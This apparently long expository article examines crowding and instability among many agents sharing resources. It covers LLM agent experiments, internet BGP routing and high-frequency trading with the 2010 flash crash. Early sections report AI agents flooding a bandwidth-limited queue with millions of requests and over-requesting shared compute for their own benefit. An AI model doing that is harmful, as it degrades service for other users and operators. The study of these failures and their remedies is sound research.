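The same researchers found crowding in more recent models. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of nine agents a job to place on one of two servers. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. A status report still listed server A as unavailable, but every agent also saw a record showing that server A had recovered.

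Groups running GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their requests to server A, so they completed about six jobs and left server B idle. Groups running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9 jobs. Agents that independently chose A about 74% of the time would have averaged 7.4 jobs. In a separate test, telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were competing did not solve the problem.

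A further experiment separated the effect of correlated choices from the effect of bias toward one option. The researchers added an unexplained number to each agent's prompt. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one, but both conditions used the same set of numbers overall. GPT-6.1 Sol sent about 74% of requests to A in both conditions, but its groups completed an average of 5.1 jobs when agents shared a number and 7.25 when they did not. Since the overall share of requests sent to A was the same, the loss came from agents in the same group making similar choices.

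Crowding onto one server does no harm until that server is full. With six jobs instead of nine, Haiku and Luna still chose A but lost nothing. If every agent chooses A and has one attempt, seven agents lose one job that B could have taken. Eight or more lose two such jobs, and never more than two, because B has only two places.

### Identical names and a flooded queue

Agents can make the same choice even when they have many options. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once in an early version of its game-building experiment, 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". That means at least 153 of the 435 pairs, or 35%, chose identical names. In the pair-counting rule, similarity between agents raises the chance that any given pair will collide. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and run on different models.

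In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. Without another way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,000 requests per accepted job. Anthropic attributes this failure to conformity, but each agent also had a reason to ask more often than its rivals. Agents that were very different from each other might have done the same, as the trading bots on blockchains did.

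Self-interest also explains the overload in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). Five agents with different jobs, such as producing images or code, shared a server with 20 units of computing power. Each could request 2 to 8 units per round. If the total, *X*, exceeded 20, the server multiplied every request by (20/*X*)². If all five requested 8 units, each received 2, whereas requests for 4 would have given everyone 4.

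Under this rule, an agent always gets more computing power by asking for more, whatever the others do. The researchers tried prompts that put the agent's own work first, put avoiding the penalty first, or ranked neither above the other. The last two reduced the waste, but none eliminated it. The server always had five users, so the test gives no evidence about density.

### Mixing different models

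If agents crowd because they think alike, using a mixture of models might reduce crowding. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of agents to name something, such as a city or a letter, and rewarded them for giving different answers. Two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for two people. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies but more often than people.

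Different models can also share habits. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models each used an identification number in the prompt to decide whether to take part in a group task. They divided the number by its maximum value and usually took part if the result was below the target rate. Given the same number, models from the two companies made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time, compared with an expected 53% if they had chosen independently. The researchers did not test groups that mixed the models. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) tested groups that mixed model families and found that their later output was no more varied than that of single-family groups.

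When capacity was scarce in Johnson's experiment, agents running different models caused more overload than agents that flipped calibrated coins, which were already independent and asked at the right rate. But among agents that learned, different models did better than identical ones, so diversity made overload worse only in comparison with the coin-flippers. Diversity offers little help against a shared bias, since a mixture of models that all ask too often still overloads the resource.

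Giving agents different information can also reduce crowding, but the effect depends on how many agents receive each kind. In the traffic game, warning 5 of 20 agents and giving the rest yesterday's travel times cut the average journey from 71 minutes to 65. Warning 15 agents instead raised the average to 80 minutes.

### Random numbers, quotas and messages

Telling agents to choose at random only partly solves the problem. In the study of identification numbers, agents in groups of four each decided whether to take part, with a target of one third. When they shared a number, about 90% of groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected if they had chosen independently. Even when agents were explicitly told to choose randomly and independently, 61% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups were unanimous.

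Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of its text, is not a reliable substitute for variety among agents. Higher temperatures made answers more varied in the experiments by Ballestero and colleagues, but still less varied than people's. In the traffic game, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 barely changed the effect of the warning.

A more dependable method is to have ordinary software draw a separate random number for each agent. In all 768 answers in the group task, three models took part exactly when their private number was below one third. The two-server study shows that the rule must cover every agent. When a rule sent agents with low numbers to server B and the others to server A, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 of a possible eight jobs. When the rule sent only the low-numbered agents to B and let the others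 choose, GPT-6 Luna did worse than with no rule, because many of the others also chose B. Mori and Johnson suggest letting a language model set the probability of asking while simple code makes the random choice.

Quotas address excessive demand directly. A limit of four units per agent would have prevented the penalty in the server test. Huang and colleagues conclude that such systems may need hard constraints rather than better prompts. Fixed quotas waste capacity if some agents need less than their share. They must apply to operators as well as agents, since an operator could otherwise get a larger share by starting more agents.

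Communication helps less predictably. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules for a shared resource. But when it asked a swarm of agents that could communicate to build impressive projects, over half chose one of the same two ideas. According to Mori and Johnson's summary of *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents that could talk formed social groups, and attendance hovered slightly above the bar's capacity.

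Knowing more about the other agents can make crowding worse. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that agents who know they are playing a copy of themselves do better when they need to match, but can do worse when they need to differ. The format of the information also matters. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), numerical summaries of the others' positions aligned groups of GPT agents, while histograms did not. Claude agents showed the reverse when they influenced one another more strongly.

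Under favourable conditions, agents can restrain their demand without sending messages. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents based on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity over ten rounds. They lowered their bids together and came close to the best joint result. However, their prompt included an explanation of why low bids would benefit everyone and instructions for responding to an agent that stopped cooperating. When the agents saw only the total of all bids, they behaved erratically, although the total was all they needed to calculate their payoffs. Low bids also reduce the seller's revenue, and agents that sell goods can use the same restraint to keep prices high.

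## Spreading instability: routing between networks on the internet

An agent can also disturb others that it never deals with directly, if its neighbours react to it and their reactions set off more. Internet routing is a large and well-documented example. The internet consists of roughly 78,000 autonomous systems, each a network under one operator, whose routers choose paths for traffic without a person approving each change. They share a set of routes, and each router can process only so many changes to it. *BGP in 2025* (Huston, 2026) explains that a router that falls behind works from an outdated picture of the network. At worst, packets then travel in circles and saturate links, which can cause further failures.

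### How networks agree on routes

Networks exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network that holds a block of addresses, called a prefix, announces it to its neighbours. A neighbour that adopts the route adds its number to the path and announces the longer path to its own neighbours. Routers reject any path that already contains their own network's number, because traffic following it would loop.

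A router often receives several routes to the same prefix. *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties* (Griffin and Wilfong, 1999) gives a simplified model of how it chooses between them. In this model, the router first picks the route with the highest local preference, a score that the operator sets, for example to favour a cheaper provider. If scores are equal, it takes the shortest path, and a fixed rule breaks any remaining tie. Other networks see the chosen route but not the scores.

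When a route fails, the network that announced it sends its neighbours a withdrawal. A neighbour that was using the route switches to the best alternative it has stored and announces that, or passes on the withdrawal if it has no alternative. Routing has converged when no router has a better route to switch to, so the updates stop.

### Trying paths that no longer exist

No router has a map of the whole internet. Each has only the routes its neighbours last announced, so when a neighbour withdraws a route, the router may switch to another that has also failed. Engineers call this path exploration.

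Suppose networks A, B and C have links to each other and to network D, and D goes offline. A switches to its stored path to D through B, while B and C switch to their stored paths through A. None of these paths works, because D is offline. The three networks then announce their new paths. Both paths that A receives contain A's own number, so it rejects them and sends a withdrawal. B and C each try one more, longer path before they also run out of paths.

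The number of possible paths grows extremely fast with the number of networks. If every network links to every other and to D, each of three networks has 5 loop-free paths to D. With five networks each has 65, and with ten each has 986,410. In *Delayed Internet Routing Convergence*, Labovitz, Ahuja and colleagues (2001) showed that routers try every one of these paths if messages arrive in the worst possible order, which they considered unlikely in practice. A timer usually makes routers wait about 30 seconds between successive announcements of a route to the same neighbour, which gives them time to hear from all their neighbours before they choose again. With this timer, and if messages arrive promptly, convergence time grows only in proportion to the number of networks. In their worked examples, three networks without the timer took 48 steps to converge, and four networks with it took 13.

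The researchers also measured convergence on the real internet. Over two years they injected more than 250,000 faults by announcing and withdrawing test prefixes through five large providers, and they recorded how the routes changed at more than 25 providers. About 70% of new or shorter routes settled within 90 seconds, compared with 5% of withdrawals and switches to longer backup routes. Switching to a backup took three minutes on average and sometimes fifteen, and packet loss rose from less than 1% to 17% or more in the first minutes.

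Labovitz and colleagues could not vary the number of networks on the real internet, but they compared providers. Geographical distance made no difference to convergence time, and a Japanese provider converged faster than a Canadian one. Delay depended on the length of the paths a provider tried. After a route was withdrawn, the slowest provider they describe tried paths averaging six networks. This suggests that the number of alternative paths matters more than the number of networks.

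### Sensible policies with no joint solution

Unlike path exploration, a conflict between policies may never end. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002) point out in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* that BGP lets operators put their own preferences ahead of distance, so it does not always choose the shortest path. There may be no set of routes that satisfies all those preferences at once.

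Griffin and Wilfong's smallest example, BAD GADGET, has four networks. Network 0 holds the destination, and networks 1, 2 and 3 link directly to it and to each other. Each of these three prefers to route through one neighbour if that neighbour is using its direct link to network 0. Network 3 prefers 2, network 2 prefers 1, and network 1 prefers 3. If the neighbour's path gets longer, the network goes back to its own direct link. Any of these policies could make sense by itself, for instance if the neighbour has a better connection.

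| Step | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | direct | direct | direct | – |
| 1 | direct | direct | through 2 | 2 is direct |
| 2 | direct | through 1 | through 2 | 1 is direct |
| 3 | direct | through 1 | direct | 2's path is now longer |
| 4 | through 3 | through 1 | direct | 3 is direct again |
| 5 | through 3 | direct | direct | 1's path is now longer |
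| 6 | through 3 | direct | through 2 | 2 is direct again |
| 7 | direct | direct | through 2 | 3's path is now longer |

Step 7 restores the routes of step 1, and the cycle starts again. Changing the order of the steps would not make the routes settle. In a stable arrangement, each network would use its preferred neighbour if that neighbour went direct, and would otherwise go direct itself. Direct and indirect networks would therefore have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks.

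Two networks can alternate, and by the same reasoning so can four. Griffin and Wilfong's two-network example, DISAGREE, has two stable arrangements and would probably settle into one of them. Adding a third network to the ring can therefore destroy stability, and adding a fourth can restore it. Stability depends on how the networks' preferences fit together, although a larger internet has more places where a bad combination could arise.

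Such a conflict can also stay hidden for years. In another example, called SURPRISE, three networks normally reach a popular website through a fast fourth network, and each has a reasonable backup plan in case its own link to that network fails. If the fast network loses its link to the website instead, all three backup plans take effect at once and produce BAD GADGET.

Finding these conflicts in advance is difficult. Griffin and Wilfong proved that deciding whether a stable set of routes exists, even for one destination, is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case as the number of networks grows. Operators may also keep their policies secret. Slowing down the updates would not resolve a conflict, because the routes would still keep changing, only more slowly.

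However, Griffin and Wilfong knew of no case in which a policy conflict had caused instability on the real internet. Business relationships help explain why. Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford proved in 2001 that routing always settles if networks follow a few rules that match ordinary commercial incentives. Each network must prefer routes through its paying customers, and carry traffic between two other networks only if at least one of them is a customer. No network may be its own customer through a chain of others. The guarantee holds for any number of networks, but it can fail when networks make exceptions to the rules.

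### May's criterion and why routing escapes it

A result from ecology suggests that a system as large as the internet should be unstable. Computer studies of randomly connected systems with 4, 7 and 10 variables had found that they suddenly became unstable once they had too many connections. In *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972), Robert May worked out where this transition occurs in large systems.

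Suppose that an ecosystem has *S* species and that a fraction *C* of all pairs interact, which May called the connectance. The strengths of the interactions vary randomly around zero with standard deviation σ. Each species, if left alone, would recover from a small disturbance at a rate of 1. A large system of this kind is almost certainly stable if

σ√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. With σ at 0.5 and *C* at 0.1, the limit is 40 species.

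*SC* is roughly the number of species each species interacts with. Adding species eventually destabilises the system if each new one interacts with a tenth of the others, but makes no difference if each interacts with only four, however many there are. Contagion has no density threshold when contacts per animal stay constant, for much the same reason.

The limit also depends on interactions being random. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2011) calculates that if every interaction is between a predator and its prey, the system in the example can have about 300 species instead of 40. These interactions partly correct themselves, because more prey feed more predators, which then reduce the prey. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) concludes that May's result remains influential because it directs attention to the structures that keep real ecosystems stable. *Will a Large Complex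 System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026) re-examines the question without random matrices and also disputes May's broad conclusion.

Internet routing violates May's assumptions in several ways. Networks connect according to business relationships rather than at random, and most have few neighbours, so connectance falls as the internet grows. In May's model, a change in one species affects all its partners at least slightly, whereas a router announces nothing to its neighbours if its best route stays the same.

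May's criterion can even predict an effect in the wrong direction. *Stability of Ecological Systems* gives a version for unevenly connected systems, in which unevenness makes instability more likely. In BGP, however, a few highly connected hubs speed up convergence by keeping paths short. May's result is therefore a useful warning about adding random connections, but it does not predict how routing behaves as the network grows.

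### Fifteen years of routing updates

In a simple baseline for growth in BGP, each network makes a fixed number of changes a day and every change reaches every router. With ten times as many networks, each router must process ten times as many updates, and the total work rises a hundredfold. This is the same arithmetic as in the pair-counting rule.

Geoff Huston, chief scientist at the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, has recorded the updates reaching one router at the edge of the internet for more than 15 years. The internet currently runs two parallel routing systems, one for the older IPv4 addresses and one for the newer IPv6 addresses. In Huston (2026), in *BGP Updates in 2025*, the IPv4 figures fall far below the baseline:

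| IPv4 | Start of 2011 | Start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 300,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Withdrawals per day | 15,000 to 20,000 | 18,000 to 25,000 |
| Daily withdrawals per 1,000 prefixes | 50 to 67 | 15 to 21 |

Prefixes quadrupled while withdrawals barely rose, apart from a temporary jump to about 75,000 a day in 2022, so withdrawals per prefix fell by about two thirds. (The yearly table in *BGP in 2025* gives 1,050,000 prefixes for January 2026, which would make the fall slightly smaller.) Prefixes are an imperfect measure of density, since one network can announce thousands of them, but the number of networks also grew, from about 40,000 in Kitsak, Elmokashfi and colleagues' 2015 paper *Long-Range Correlations and Memory in the Dynamics of Internet Interdomain Routing* to 77,900 in the IPv4 system in January 2026.

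A withdrawal may also be the correct response to a broken cable rather than a failure, so the time that routes take to settle is a better measure of harm. In IPv4, the average settling time rose between 2014 and 2020 but has since returned to its earlier range of 20 to 50 seconds, even though the system is now much larger.

IPv6 has behaved differently. Its daily updates grew at the same rate as its number of prefixes until 2022, which matches the baseline for each router. Daily updates then levelled off until 2024 and almost doubled in 2025. About 10% of IPv6 prefixes change on a typical day. The share was about 20% from 2018 to late 2022, but Huston suspects that an oscillation in one of the two networks supplying the router's data caused much of this increase.

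Problems in IPv6 can also last for months because few people notice them. When an IPv6 connection fails, many applications silently switch to IPv4. This protects users but removes the complaints that would lead an operator to fix the fault.

A small number of networks cause much of the activity. In the period Huston measured in December 2025, 50 networks were the source of a third of all IPv4 updates, and fewer than 5% of the unstable prefixes accounted for half. Adding one network with an unstable configuration may therefore increase updates more than adding a thousand stable ones.

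APNIC found the same imbalance on an ordinary day, 8 May 2025, when 80% of IPv4 prefixes had no updates. Additions and removals of prefixes could have explained about 5,000 updates across the two systems, but the router received almost a million. Much of the rest came from networks adjusting how traffic reaches them. For example, one Mexican network generated more than 30,000 updates, mostly by moving its prefixes between four providers. The network making the adjustment benefits, but routers everywhere have to process the updates. Huston compares this to the overuse of common land.

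Bursts of updates can be far larger than the average suggests. Kitsak and colleagues studied four large backbone networks over eight and a half years. One received about 250 updates a minute on average, but occasionally more than 100,000. Earlier research that they cite found that the average number of updates in the backbone had grown about as fast as the number of networks. The IPv4 withdrawals in Huston's data grew more slowly, perhaps because the studies covered different periods and used routers in different positions.

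APNIC's *BGP updates in 2025* (2026), a version of Huston's report, concludes that update activity remains stable in both IPv4 and IPv6 and that no measure shows unsustainable growth. That seems fair for IPv4 but is hard to reconcile with the number of IPv6 updates, which almost doubled in a year.

### Timers, hubs and better software

Huston considers the timer the most likely reason that update rates have stayed so low. Routers typically wait a random 27 to 30 seconds, then send only the latest state of each route that has changed. A route that changes every second therefore produces about 3,000 updates a day for each neighbour instead of 86,400.

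The timer limits how often one route can change, but not how many routes can change at once. It also doesn't get longer as load increases, unlike the back-off that internet senders use when a link is congested. Huston therefore warns that BGP could amplify instability if many networks adopted unstable configurations. The timer also delays useful updates, because routers must wait before announcing a working alternative. Huston expects a shorter timer to increase the number of updates, but does not know by how much.

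Stronger damping can do harm. Many operators once used "route flap damping", under which a router temporarily ignores a route that changes too often. But a single failure can trigger several updates through path exploration, so a healthy route could exceed the limit and become unreachable. Operators of many networks later abandoned the practice.

Huston's other explanation is the shape of the internet. A small core of highly connected networks links a much larger number of networks at the edge. In APNIC's one-day study, the ten best-connected networks accounted for 82% of links between IPv4 networks, and the average path crossed only 3.4 networks. New networks mostly attach to the existing core, so the internet grows without its paths getting longer. Updates about a change reach the core quickly and then go straight to the edge, with few alternative paths to explore on the way.

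Labovitz and colleagues calculated their worst case for an internet in which every network has a link to every other, partly because they thought the internet was becoming less hierarchical. The calculation is correct for that model, but the internet did not develop that way. The average IPv4 path has become shorter, and Huston describes a continuing trend towards centralisation.

Neither explanation is complete. IPv4 and IPv6 use the same routing protocol, run over much of the same infrastructure and have similar hubs, yet updates rose with the number of prefixes in IPv6 but not in IPv4. If timers and hubs were enough to keep updates steady, IPv6 should have stayed flat too. Huston says there is no obvious reason for IPv4 withdrawals to remain steady as the number of prefixes quadruples. He also cannot explain why IPv4 updates held steady for years, then rose and fell again, or why so few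 networks cause so much of the instability in IPv6.

Better software has sometimes made a larger difference than either. *Internet Routing Instability* (Labovitz, Malan and Jahanian, 1998) reports that instability in the 1990s was occasionally severe enough to cut connections inside national networks. Most of the instability in 1997 came from software bugs and manufacturers' design choices. After providers installed corrected software, instability fell by several orders of magnitude, even though the internet was growing rapidly.

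### Small emulated networks

Researchers can't add thousands of networks to the internet as an experiment, but they can vary the size of an emulated one. In *Routing centralization across domains via SDN*, Kotronis, Gämperli and Dimitropoulos (2016) ran real routing software on 8, 16 and 32 emulated networks. In each run, a customer network lost its main connection and switched to a backup. They repeated each setting 20 times and measured the average rate of routing updates until the routes settled.

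| Networks | Updates per second | Upper figure, divided by networks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 to 3 | 0.4 |
| 16 | up to 12 | 0.75 |
| 32 | up to 60 | 1.9 |

The upper figure rose 20-fold while the number of networks rose fourfold. It therefore grew as about the 2.2 power of the number of networks, slightly faster than the number of pairs. Convergence time also doubled with each doubling of size, so the total number of updates per failure must have grown faster still.

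If the same slope continued up to 78,000 networks, one failure would cause more than a billion updates a second. The router in APNIC's one-day study received about eight IPv4 updates a second from all causes. The first figure describes the reaction to a single failure and the second is a daily average at one router, but that difference can't explain most of a gap this large. The slope must therefore flatten somewhere between 32 networks and the size of the real internet.

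The emulation also casts some doubt on Huston's two explanations. When Kotronis and colleagues set the timer to zero, the results hardly changed. They attribute this to their software, which delayed announcements but not withdrawals, and withdrawals caused most of the path exploration. The shape of the network also mattered little, even when hubs dominated it, though fully connected networks did somewhat worse. However, a hub among 32 networks is very different from one with thousands of neighbours, and all the emulated networks simply chose the shortest path.

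Handing control of several networks to one central program reduced the problem. With 32 networks, convergence time fell by more than half as the share under central control rose from 50% to 75%. Rival companies might not accept this, but a single operator with many agents could.

### Leaks, hijacks and filters

Routine updates are a poor guide to the most damaging routing failures, in which networks accept and repeat a false announcement. In a hijack, a network announces a prefix that belongs to someone else, deliberately or by mistake. In a route leak, it passes on a genuine route to networks that should not have received it. Both can spread quickly because BGP itself does not check whether an announcement is legitimate. Routers also send each packet along the most specific matching route, so they choose a false route to a small block of addresses over the correct route to a larger block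 that contains it.

On 25 April 1997, a router at a small American provider with the network number AS7007 announced a large part of the internet's routing table as its own. It had split the address blocks into smaller ones, so other routers preferred its routes and sent it traffic it could not handle. The disruption lasted hours, partly because the false routes kept circulating after the provider disconnected the router.

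In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to stop access to YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a route to a small block of YouTube's addresses. Its international provider accepted the announcement and passed it on, and YouTube became unreachable for much of the world for about two hours. YouTube responded by announcing routes to the same block and then to smaller ones, but the incident ended only after the provider stopped relaying the false route.

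In June 2024, one Brazilian network announced a route to 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service for looking up website names. At about the same time, another Brazilian network leaked Cloudflare's genuine route for the surrounding block of addresses. Some users in many countries lost access to the service or found it slow.

In each case one network made the first mistake, but it would have stayed local if other networks had not passed it on. If every network has a fixed chance of making such a mistake, incidents should rise in proportion to the number of networks. If each incident also affects a fixed share of all networks, total harm should rise with the square of that number. Neither prediction can be tested with Huston's data, because a hijack as serious as YouTube's needs only one false prefix and would barely register among hundreds of thousands of daily updates.

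Filtering limits how far a mistake can spread. A provider keeps a list of the prefixes that each customer may announce and discards any other announcements. Such a filter at Pakistan Telecom's provider would have confined the false route. But filtering mainly benefits other networks, which weakens the provider's incentive to maintain the list.

Origin validation lets any network check an announcement for itself. The holder of an address block signs a public record that names the network allowed to announce it and limits how small the announced blocks may be. Routers can then reject announcements that contradict the record. With suitable records, this would have exposed the false routes of 1997 and 2008. It cannot detect a leak in which the originating network is correct and only the path is wrong, as when Cloudflare's genuine route was leaked in 2024. It also works only where operators have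 published records and configured their routers to reject mismatches, so a false route can still spread through networks that do not check.

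## Fast feedback: high-frequency traders in one market

Trading programs on an exchange all trade from the same list of orders and can react to each other within thousandths of a second, so a disturbance can pass between them many times before a person notices it. Internet routers, by comparison, usually wait about half a minute before they announce another change to the same route.

### Order books and fast traders

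An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the open offers to buy and sell a stock or contract. The highest price a buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price a seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Suppose the book contains offers to buy 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.99 and 100 at $9.90. A trader who immediately sells 50 shares gets $10.00 for each and leaves the bid unchanged, but one who sells 250 uses up the first two offers and pushes the bid down to $9.90. A market is liquid if traders can quickly buy or sell large amounts without moving the price much.

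Market makers post offers to buy and to sell, and try to earn the spread between the two prices. They avoid holding large positions because they lose money on the stock they hold if the price falls. High-frequency traders use automated programs and very fast connections to trade many times a second, and they usually hold almost nothing at the end of the day. Some mainly make markets, others mainly accept other traders' offers, and many do both.

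The shared resource here is the set of offers in the order book, and density is the activity of the fast traders relative to those offers. The number of fast traders is a poor guide to density because a few of them do much of the trading. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. It classified only 16 as high-frequency traders, but these accounted for 34% of the volume over three ordinary days.

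### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The E-mini market was already volatile on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, and liquidity was thinning. The standard account of what followed comes from a joint report by the staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders, other intermediaries and arbitrageurs were among the first buyers. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market.

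The fast traders had little room to take on more contracts. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, these traders' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied. Shortly before the low point, the fast traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had just bought. By then, much of the trading was between fast traders. The official report found that in 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

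This rapid trading raised the volume, which was the only signal that the selling program used to set its speed. Volume figures from the exchange operator CME Group show how strong the effect could be:

| Five minutes starting at | E-mini contracts traded | 9% of that volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 | 73,880 | 6,600 |
| 2:35 | 161,723 | 14,600 |
| 2:40 | 247,653 | 22,300 |

The last column is only a guide, because the program started at 2:32 and worked from the previous minute's volume. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. Offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

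At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard is designed to act when a chain of stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, would move the price too far. During the pause, traders could still add, change or cancel orders. The market then reopened with an auction. Prices steadied and began to recover, and the E-mini was back near its earlier level by about 3 p.m.

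Trading in individual shares remained disorderly after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded at about $40, briefly sold for one cent.

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the fast traders had behaved unusually. The second-by-second relationship between these traders' holdings and the price was about the same during the fall as on the three previous days. That relationship did change for the slower market makers. The fast traders' usual rules therefore seem to have been harmless under ordinary selling but did nothing to stop a crash when selling was extreme.

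More fast traders could in principle have absorbed more of the selling. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors tried to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. Each of the 16 fast traders could hold about 250 contracts, so absorbing the difference would have taken about 120 such traders. But fast traders typically sold soon after buying, so a larger group might only have traded the same contracts among themselves faster.

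### Disputes about the cause

FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that the fund company, Waddell & Reed, denied that its order had disrupted the market. In 2015 the US government charged another trader, Navinder Sarao, who worked from London. It alleged that he had contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

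Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, doubt that spoofing caused the crash. Using the full order book, they confirmed that sell orders had piled up in the hour before it, but only at prices far from the current one. On the days they sampled, such distant orders had almost no relationship to later prices. They think the fund's large order, placed in an already unsettled market, is enough to explain the crash, but they cannot rule out that some programs reacted to the distant orders.

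Menkveld (2017) emphasises the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally connect a seller in one market with buyers in others. If arbitrage breaks down, the seller can sell only to local buyers, and a large order moves the price much further.

The role of the pause is also uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a popular S&P 500 fund reached the market later and later from about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to mark the trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. This happened at almost the same time as the pause, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The delays may also have been only a symptom of heavy trading.

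Heavy message traffic was not enough to cause a crash. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled more messages than on any earlier day. Prices that afternoon in 2011 followed a path similar to the 2010 one but did not suddenly collapse.

The same researchers built a simulation in which the probability of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to slower traders who care about an asset's underlying value. By this reasoning, a market can become dangerously dense with fast traders when slow traders leave, even if no fast traders arrive. However, this relationship comes from a model, and one historical crash cannot show how the risk changes with the number of fast traders.

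### Crashes and spikes within a second

Smaller events are common. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson et al., 2012; revised 2013) identified 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in American share prices between 2006 and 2011. In a crash, the price fell at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. Spikes met the same criteria for rising prices. This averages about 14 events per trading day across all the shares.

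Johnson and colleagues found that the statistical pattern changed for crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. They interpreted this as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone, because people cannot react that quickly.

They explained the shift with a model similar to the minority game. Over several seconds, people and programs can choose among many strategies, and their orders partly cancel out. Within a fraction of a second, a program can process only a little information, so there are few distinct strategies. If traders outnumber strategies, many traders act alike and the price jumps.

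The researchers could not test this explanation directly because the data contain prices but not the identity or number of the traders. They instead inferred crowding from the pattern of events. The period also included the 2008 financial crisis, when prices were volatile for other reasons.

Single large orders can explain many of the events. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Golub, Keane and Poon studied the four most volatile months of the period and attributed most events to market rules and a type of order that can take offers on several exchanges at once without waiting for better prices elsewhere. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2018), by Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, found that one order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of events. If one order used up the few orders available, the event was not an interaction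 failure, even if a machine sent the order. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) also considers human traders' behaviour as a possible cause, and extends the comparison from 2007–2008 to 2014 and 2021, by which time machines did almost all the trading.

### What happens when more fast traders arrive

The Bank of Canada (2011) observed that the growth of high-frequency trading had coincided with higher volumes, narrower spreads and lower volatility, at least when markets were not under stress. Much else changed in those years, including exchange technology. Studies of individual entries into a market provide better evidence.

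*Competition Among High-Frequency Traders, and Market Quality* (Breckenfelder, 2019) examines the Swedish stock market, where large international high-frequency firms began trading in 2009. It compares trading in that market with and without competition between high-frequency traders, and tracks how the difference changes as firms enter. When these traders competed, more of their trading was speculative, meaning that they accepted other people's offers in the hope of profiting from the next price move. Liquidity also fell, and short-term volatility rose.

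Fast traders choose which shares to enter, so they might have moved into shares that were about to become more volatile. To address this, Breckenfelder used a reform of tick sizes, the smallest steps by which prices can change. According to an earlier version of the study, the reform caused fast traders to start trading in certain shares, so their entry did not depend on what was happening to those shares at the time. In the later version, Breckenfelder also uses the reform to separate the effect of competition from the effect of more high-frequency trading overall.

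In a summary of the research, Breckenfelder (2020) explains that competition among high-frequency traders brings more fast trading and larger volumes, which improve liquidity, but also encourages speculative strategies, which reduce it. In Sweden, the effect of speculative strategies was larger.

Brogaard and Garriott (2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *High-Frequency Trading Competition*, which followed Alpha, a new Canadian exchange where 11 high-frequency firms started trading over four years. As more of them arrived, Alpha's spreads approached those of the Toronto Stock Exchange, the comparison market. Trading on Alpha also became cheaper for everyone else, by two measures based on the prices traders actually paid.

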